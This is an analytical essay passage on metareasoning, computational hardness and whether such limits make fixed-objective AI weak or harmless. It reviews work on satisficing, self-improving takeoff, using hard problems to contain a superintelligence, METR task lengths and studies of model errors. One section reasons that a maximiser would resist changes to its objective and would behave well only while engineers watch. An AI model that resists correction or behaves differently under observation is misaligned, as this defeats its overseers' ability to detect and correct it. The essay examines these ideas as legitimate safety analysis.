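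*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) illustrates this regress with a Mars rover planning its next move as a sandstorm approaches. At each moment, the rover can either act on its current plan or run its planning program for one more step. Lin treats this choice as a separate Markov decision process, whose states combine the state of the world with the state of the program. Solving it takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program to completion. But the method in the proof lists the program's states by running it to completion, and by then the rover already has the program's answer. Lin concludes that optimal deliberation is impractical, and develops approximations that treat each planning step as the last.

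An agent can sometimes avoid deciding how long to think if it has a modest amount of extra computing power. Russell and Subramanian describe an agent that runs a program designed for a deadline of one second, then others designed for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer. Whenever it is interrupted after the first second, it has finished a program designed for at least a quarter of the time that has passed. On a machine four times as fast, it would therefore do at least as well as a program built for that exact deadline. This method requires a signal when time is up. If there is no such signal and delay just costs money, someone has to give the agent an aspiration level at which to stop.

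Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether the regress makes it incoherent to describe someone with limited reasoning as choosing the best way to think. In one example, a person can take $100 or accept a gamble that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. She has all the facts but doesn't know what they imply. She could do the calculation or buy a book of methods for doing it, but she may be unsure how well either would work. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which she could try to reduce in further ways.

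Lipman proves that this expansion ends in a set of options that already includes every available way of resolving the person's uncertainty about those options. Levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on may not be enough to reach this set, because a procedure could use a computation from every level and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence beyond all the finite numbers. The proof also needs a limit on how many aspects of her uncertainty a single computation can address, although the limit can be infinite. Once the set is complete, the person picks whichever option seems best to her.

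She doesn't have to think through this sequence, because only the theorist uses it. Lipman's proof doesn't construct the set either, and it takes the person's perceptions as given, however wrong they are. It shows that the description is coherent, but not that she will think well. For instance, only about one in 1,150 numbers of that size is prime, so if the number was picked at random, she should gamble without calculating, and knowing the answer first would be worth only about 9 cents. Someone who thought primes were common might pay far more for it and still be choosing what seemed best to her.

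### Does the designer face the same problem?

Bounded optimality ends the regress by leaving the optimisation to a designer. The agent runs its program without checking whether a better one exists. But the designer then has to search for the best program, and a computer with 8 megabytes of memory could hold any one of 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

In the worst case, designing the best program for an agent is at least as hard as solving the agent's problem. If a machine will face a single known knapsack problem and has only enough time to print an answer, its designer has to solve the problem to write the best program. Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for agents more complicated than their letter sorter.

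Moving the problem to a designer can still make it much easier, because the designer can work before the deadline and the result can be used many times. If designing a letter sorter costs a million dollars and it sorts a billion letters, the design costs a tenth of a cent per letter. The designer can also settle for a program that is nearly the best. Russell and Subramanian show that small errors in learning the individual methods and estimating their accuracy make the finished sequence only slightly worse. Designing in advance helps much less with a decision that arises only once and resembles nothing the designer prepared for.

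People face a similar limit. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that evolution and learning are imperfect and that even a resource-rational mind might need heuristics to choose its heuristics.

### How hard is it to choose computations well?

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that choosing computations well is intractable in several simple settings, unless P equals NP. In one, a newspaper company has five hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save by spending any amount of time on each city. It saves the most by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second, but if it had six hours, it should spend them all on the third.

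This problem is NP-complete because an algorithm may need a long setup period before it achieves anything, and deciding which setups are worth the time is a knapsack problem. It is easy if the time divides into a modest number of steps, just as a knapsack problem is easy when the weights are small. It is also easy if every extra minute on a city saves no more than the minute before, because the company can then keep giving the next minute to whichever city offers the largest saving. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real algorithms often break this condition, for instance when a route planner exhausts one kind of improvement and switches to another.

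Choosing which questions to ask can be harder still. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a robot at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but the wrong choice destroys the robot. Unless it is certain, it should walk away, which is worth 0. It can check whether it is indoors, drop an object and listen, or try to walk around the gap. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because only that test could identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first and let the result determine the second test. The expected value is then 5/12, compared with 1/3 if it starts with the indoor check.

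In general, planning such a series of questions is PSPACE-hard. This concerns the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm don't intend their results as an argument against reasoning about computation. The robot would still get 80% of the best possible value by always choosing the test that would be best if no other tests followed.

### Can behaviour reveal a satisficer?

In the search example, the maximiser takes the first plan worth at least 0.986. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.986 does the same, so an observer could not tell them apart, however many times they solved this problem.

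Changing the effort that search requires can distinguish a maximiser from a satisficer. If examining a plan took a hundredth of the effort, the maximiser would raise its threshold to about 0.9986 and examine ten times as many plans on average. A satisficer with a fixed standard would search as before, but satisficers can also adjust their standards. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who showed in 2011 that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for some problems in which gathering information takes effort. Such an agent would also change how much it searched, so this test would not distinguish it from a maximiser.

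Another test is to offer two plans that the agent has already examined, worth 0.99 and 0.995. A maximiser takes the better one, but a satisficer might take either. Even this isn't conclusive, because comparing two known values may take effort. People often fail to consider every option even when information is freely available, and some economists explain this by the effort that attention requires.

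An observer who can assume any hidden cost can make almost any stopping rule look optimal. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, an aspiration level of *a* is optimal when each look costs (1 − *a*)<sup>2</sup>/2. Someone who always accepts the first plan worth at least 0.8 might therefore be a satisficer, or a maximiser for whom each look costs 0.02.

So researchers have to measure or control the costs independently. In some perception experiments, people earn points for correctly judging, for example, whether more dots are moving left or right. Researchers can calculate how long people should watch to earn points as fast as possible. Lieder and Griffiths report that people watch longer than this before answering.

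A mismatch like this need not count against resource-rational analysis, because Lieder and Griffiths present it as a method for building models. When a prediction fails, researchers can revise the assumed costs and try again. In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slip from recommending this method to claiming that people are resource-rational. A good fit is weak evidence for that claim if researchers chose the costs to produce it.

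## Do these limits make a machine with a fixed objective impossible or weak?

No machine can find the global optimum of every problem, because some problems are both hard and large. But a machine can have a fixed objective without always finding the optimum, and nothing so far shows that such a machine would be weak or harmless. Critics of the idea of powerful AI often treat the claims that such a machine is impossible, weak or harmless as a single claim, although each needs different premises.

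| Conclusion | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| No machine always finds the global optimum | Some of its problems have no fast algorithm (premise 3) and are too large for a slow one (premise 2) |
| No machine holds a fixed objective | An agent has an objective only if it always makes the best possible choice, or training weeds out machines that have one |
| Machines gain little over people | People already get close to the best achievable results, or better results bring little benefit |
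| Machines with fixed objectives are harmless | Serious harm requires something that the limits rule out, or people can always stop it in time |

Hardness theorems apply to people as well as machines, so they don't show that machines gain little over people. If P differs from NP, for example, both brains and computers are limited, but either could still do better than the other. Aaronson made this point when he said that robots would only need better heuristics than ours. Machines that gained only a little over people could still do harm, because people have done enormous harm without a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

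### The argument from diminishing returns

The writer Ramez Naam uses complexity to argue against a rapid "takeoff", in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his example from chemistry, that simulating molecules is still difficult even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size.

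Naam suggests that designing intelligence may be similar. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could supposedly design only a machine 70% as intelligent as itself.

This contradicts Naam's own starting point. Suppose the team has an intelligence of 1 and has built a machine with an intelligence of 2, which took 2<sup>2</sup>, or 4, units of effort. The machine works twice as well as the team, so in the same time it can put in 8 units and build a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83. That is 41% more intelligent than itself, not 30% less. Each later machine improves by a smaller amount, and their intelligence approaches 4.

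So progress slows down in this model, as Naam expected, but only after the machines reach nearly four times the intelligence of the original team. The model also gives every machine the same time and equipment. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that a machine could use more computers. In this model, a machine with an intelligence of 4 could build one with an intelligence of 8 with four times the usual effort. None of these numbers is a forecast, since nobody knows how to measure intelligence on such a scale or how the difficulty of designing it grows.

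Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, makes a related argument about jobs. He says some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need not fear running out of work, at least for now. Branwen replies that chess and Go are also computationally hard, yet machines already play both better than any person.

### Branwen's eight steps

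Neither Naam nor Myhrvold sets out every step from hard problems to weak machines. Branwen fills in the gaps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to difficult complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
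5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So a machine that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each machine has only small consequences, so do all machines together.
8. So intelligent machines will make little difference in the long run.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes most of them. The claim that most tasks are hard relies on theorems about worst cases and exact answers, whereas agents can often approximate, specialise or change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates less well than a person can follow lines painted on the floor. Hard general problems can provably have easy instances, but Branwen offers only examples to support the further claim that real tasks are usually manageable.

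A reader of *10 quick takes about AGI* suggested that even a very intelligent agent would eventually have to search by trial and error, as evolution does, and would run into the same explosion of possibilities. The author replied that people design engines and computer processors with far fewer trials than evolution would need, but rightly called this weak evidence because it considers only problems that people have solved. Another reader pointed out that the popular fear is of a machine that succeeds at the first attempt. The author answered that a machine that needs to experiment could do so, perhaps quickly and cheaply.

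Branwen disputes the claim that the best agent can solve only slightly larger tasks, arguing that faster hardware and better programming can multiply the size of the tasks an agent can handle. Whether they can depends on how the work grows with the size of the task. A computer that is 1,000 times faster can handle a problem about 32 times larger if the work grows with the square of the size, but only about ten more items if the work doubles with each added item.

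Better methods can help much more than faster hardware. Exhaustive search is hopeless for a tour of 81 stops, but Helsgaun's team solved one with 81,998. So two agents with the same hardware can differ enormously in the size of problem they can solve. However, people can use good programs too, so showing that machines would keep an advantage requires comparing them with people who have computers.

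Branwen also gives examples of small advantages that bring large rewards. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a haulier whose profit margin is a few per cent gains a lot by cutting costs by 1%. In chess, the rating formula gives a leading program of 2016 an expected score of 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Branwen calculates that the program would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time, although this treats the expected score as the chance of winning and ignores draws. These examples show that small advantages can matter, but not how often they do. In noughts and crosses, for instance, a better player gains nothing against a competent one.

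Small rewards can also accumulate. If one of two equally large firms gains 1% on its rival every year, it will be 2.7 times its rival's size after a century. It is uncertain whether a machine could keep gaining for that long, since rivals can copy its methods or combine against it.

Finally, many machines together might have a large effect even if each one is weak. A Go champion is selected from millions of children and trained for 15 years or more, while anyone can copy a Go program onto another computer. Branwen imagines running copies of human minds on computers. These copies would be no better than people at hard problems, but billions of them could still transform the economy. This is also a conjecture, but it doesn't depend on machines being able to solve larger problems.

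Branwen claims that any one of these objections destroys the argument. An objection does so if it refutes a premise, but the conclusion could still be true for another reason.

### Could hard problems contain a machine?

Adams draws a more hopeful conclusion from complexity. An artificial superintelligence would face many problems it couldn't solve efficiently, just as people do, and engineers could use such problems to build further barriers. Cryptographers already do this by designing codes that an attacker can read only by solving a hard problem or stealing the key.

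Adams gives routing, satisfiability and the knapsack problem as examples of natural barriers. All three are NP-complete in their yes-or-no forms, but practical programs often solve large instances of them. Codes are stronger barriers, because cryptographers choose problems that are hard on almost every instance.

Even if a code is unbreakable, an attacker may be able to get the message another way. Branwen cites documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency, which show that the agency avoided the mathematical problem by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables between data centres and stealing keys. *10 quick takes about AGI* says that even a superintelligence may be unable to break some codes, but that this is unlikely to limit what it could do in the world.

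Adams mainly argues that fears about superintelligence are too vague to justify extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of AI research, and that anyone who proposes such measures should have a theory at least as rigorous as complexity theory. By the same standard, the claim that computational hardness will keep a machine from causing serious harm also needs a proof, which would have to show that every way of causing such harm requires solving a hard problem.

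### Is human-level cognition too hard to learn?

In 2024 Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued for a much stronger result in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that no practical method can learn human-level cognition from data. If they are right, and engineers would have to use machine learning to build a machine with human-level cognition, there is no need to ask what it would do with its objective.

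Van Rooij and colleagues imagine a learning method that receives examples of situations and of how people behave in them. It has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They prove that this is intractable by a reduction from another learning problem, in which each example has a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that problems of this kind are NP-hard under reductions that may use randomness.

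If a fast method could always learn suitable behaviour, it could also settle this question. One would give it the labelled examples, then test the resulting program on new examples. If the program did better than chance, a perfect short program would have to exist. So a fast method that always worked would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

Michael Guerzhoy replied later in 2024, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The reduction can produce examples with almost any pattern, but people behave in particular ways. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely, showing that human-like data include the hard cases, and allowing for a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others.

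This gap matters, for example, when the examples are photographs and the labels say whether each contains a cat. Learning to predict arbitrary labels is just as hard as before, but neural networks learned to recognise cats years ago. Guerzhoy's objection shows that van Rooij and colleagues' proof is about learning in general, not about learning to behave like people. It doesn't prove that human-level cognition is learnable.

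### Would training weed out maximisers?

Some critics accept that a machine could hold a fixed objective but think that training would eliminate such a machine. Engineers develop AI systems largely by trial and error and discard versions that behave badly. A machine that pursued its objective regardless of the harm would sooner or later do something bad enough for people to notice and delete it. It could escape deletion only if its cheating stayed minor or if it overpowered everyone, so gradual trial and error would be unlikely to produce a machine that attempted more than minor cheating. A maximiser would also have a reason to resist any change to its objective, which would make it a nuisance to its owners.

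This argument assumes that machines improve gradually, that humanity is difficult to overpower, and that owners punish harmful behaviour. An army that wants a weapon, or a firm that profits from the harm, may not punish it. The argument doesn't depend on intractability, because engineers would still delete machines that did visible harm even if someone found a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

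The main weakness of this argument is that engineers select machines by their behaviour, not directly by their objectives. A machine that expected engineers to delete it for causing harm would have a reason to behave well while they were watching, whatever its objective. Selection could still make fixed objectives less common, but good behaviour in training wouldn't prove that this had happened.

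A related argument, that global maximisers are impractical because nobody wants to wait for a perfect answer, applies only to machines that ignore the harm of delay. A haulier would soon replace a program that spent a year finding a route 2% shorter. But an agent whose fixed objective penalises delay can stop early, as in the search examples.

### How long a task can AI models complete?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was much shorter.

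The 16 hours are how long a person would need to do the task, not how long the model works or how far ahead its objective extends. METR gives only a lower limit because its tests contain too few longer tasks to measure beyond that. The tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, so success rates may be lower in jobs where people disagree about what counts as finished.

The length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail during each hour of a task, measured by the time a person would need. If it completes half of all 16-hour tasks, it will complete 80% of tasks that take about five hours and 99% of those that take 14 minutes. On 160-hour tasks, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Real agents need not follow this pattern, because they can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

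METR's results are evidence against the idea that hard problems keep machines from completing long tasks. They don't show whether the models have fixed objectives, because a model can finish a job well without having an objective beyond it.

### Do errors become more random in longer tasks?

A machine that fails because it has the wrong objective should tend to fail in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail this way or inconsistently. They ran the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the average error into two parts:

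error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the shortest round is 43 km. A model that always answers 49 km has a squared error of 36, all of it from bias. A model that answers 37 km half the time and 49 km the other half also has an average squared error of 36, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this calculation for probabilities.

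The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so they split the attempts at each task into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were still much less consistent, though about as accurate on average.

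Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models, or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks had less bias (consistent error) and less variance (inconsistent error), but bias fell faster with size. They seemed to learn where to go faster than they learned to follow a long path reliably.

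Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this less strongly than they appear to, because behaviour doesn't necessarily vary more when variance accounts for a larger share of the error. If one model's error has 10 units of bias and 10 of variance, and a better model's has 1 unit of bias and 4 of variance, the share from variance rises from 50% to 80% even though the variance falls by more than half.

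The comparison of longer and shorter attempts doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency either. A model might reason for longer because it is already confused. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, every model except Sonnet 4 made slightly more consistent errors.

Varied behaviour does not rule out a fixed objective either. Open-ended safety questions had no single correct answer, so the researchers measured only how much the answers to them varied in meaning. A program that picked at random among the dispatcher's 24 routes of 43 km would look inconsistent by that measure, although it would minimise the distance every time.

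The tests were also unlikely to reveal a machine that consistently pursued the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what the developers wanted and what they rewarded. They warn that such a mismatch could become the main source of error as models improve and other errors shrink.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems that change over time. But programs that play chess well are also a vanishingly small fraction of all possible programs, and engineers can build them because they don't choose programs at random.

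Averaging many answers reduces variance. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't do this in the real world, because it can't undo an action and try again. But an agent that measures the results of its actions can often correct errors before they grow, like the player with the six-way sensor.

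### A proposed limit on planning by language models

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, claims that the design of a language model limits how far it can plan. The theorem covers transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. If a transformer has *L* layers, each handling *d* numbers per word, and the world has *s* states and *a* possible actions, then the longest plan it can reliably produce grows no faster than

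*L*<sup>2</sup> log *d* / (log *s* + log *a*).

Guo argues that each step of a plan must specify a state and an action, which takes log *s* + log *a* bits, while the network can pass on only a limited number of bits as it reasons. For a 32-layer network of width 4,096 planning how to stack four blocks, Guo gives a limit of 89 steps. The formula gives about 1,257, so the 89 depends on a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The longest plans Guo observed averaged fewer than two steps, so even a correct limit of 89 would explain little about these failures.

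The supporting proof also has serious problems. To find how long reasoning stays reliable, Guo divides a capacity proportional to the model's width, *d*, by a requirement proportional to log *d*, and treats *d* and log *d* as cancelling. At a width of 4,096, this removes a factor of about 340. Guo also defines reasoning depth as the number of words or word fragments generated, multiplied by the number of layers. But the measured limit for a 32-layer model is 27, which by this definition is less than one word or fragment. The experiments evidently counted steps in the task, so they don't test the quantity in the theorem.

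The experiments are more informative than the theorem. In their conference paper *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked twelve models to rearrange a list by swapping neighbouring items. Accuracy fell below 50% once the shortest solution reached a length between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. GPT-4o, for example, solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50.

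These puzzles are computationally easy. Repeatedly swapping any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order, until none is left, always solves them in the fewest moves. The models failed because they made mistakes in keeping track of the list, not because there were too many possibilities. So the results don't support premise 3, but they show that a model can be unreliable at long tasks even when an easy method exists.

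Guo and colleagues suggest that the chance of a mistake rises with each step as the model finds it harder to pick out the current state from everything it has written. For GPT-4o, they fit a mistake rate that starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The chance of completing *m* steps without a mistake is then about

e<sup>−0.02*m* − 0.0005*m*<sup>2</sup></sup>.

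This falls to 50% after about 22 steps. An agent that needs a 95% chance of success can manage only two.

Guo and colleagues attribute the rising rate of mistakes to the model's design. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 correct solutions, its accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. But a test on one small model can't establish that no amount of training would help. They also calculate that the total capacity of a model's attention mechanism is far larger than these puzzles require, but acknowledge that nobody has proved a link between that capacity and the mistakes.

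### Do tools and external memory escape the limit?

Models can get past this limit by using tools. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the twelve models solved between 17% and 42% unaided, and between 76% and 94% with a program that finds exact solutions. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in passing the puzzle to the program or copying its answer. Guo accepts that the thesis's limits don't apply to models with tools, because the calculation no longer has to take place inside the network. METR lets models write and run programs, which explains how a model can lose track of a list after 25 swaps and still complete software tasks that take a person many hours.

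However, the perfect solver did all the planning for the models, so the improvement shows the most that a tool could contribute to this task. Many real problems have no such solver, and when a problem is NP-hard, a tool has the same limits as any other computer.

External memory could help even without a solver. Suppose a model saves the current list to a file after each swap, then starts again with only that list and the goal. If Guo and colleagues are right about why mistakes become more common, the mistake rate should stay near 2% per swap, and the chance of completing 30 swaps correctly would rise from about 35% to 55%. If the model also checked each swap and corrected 95% of its mistakes, the chance would be about 97%. These figures are estimates, because their experiments didn't test either method.
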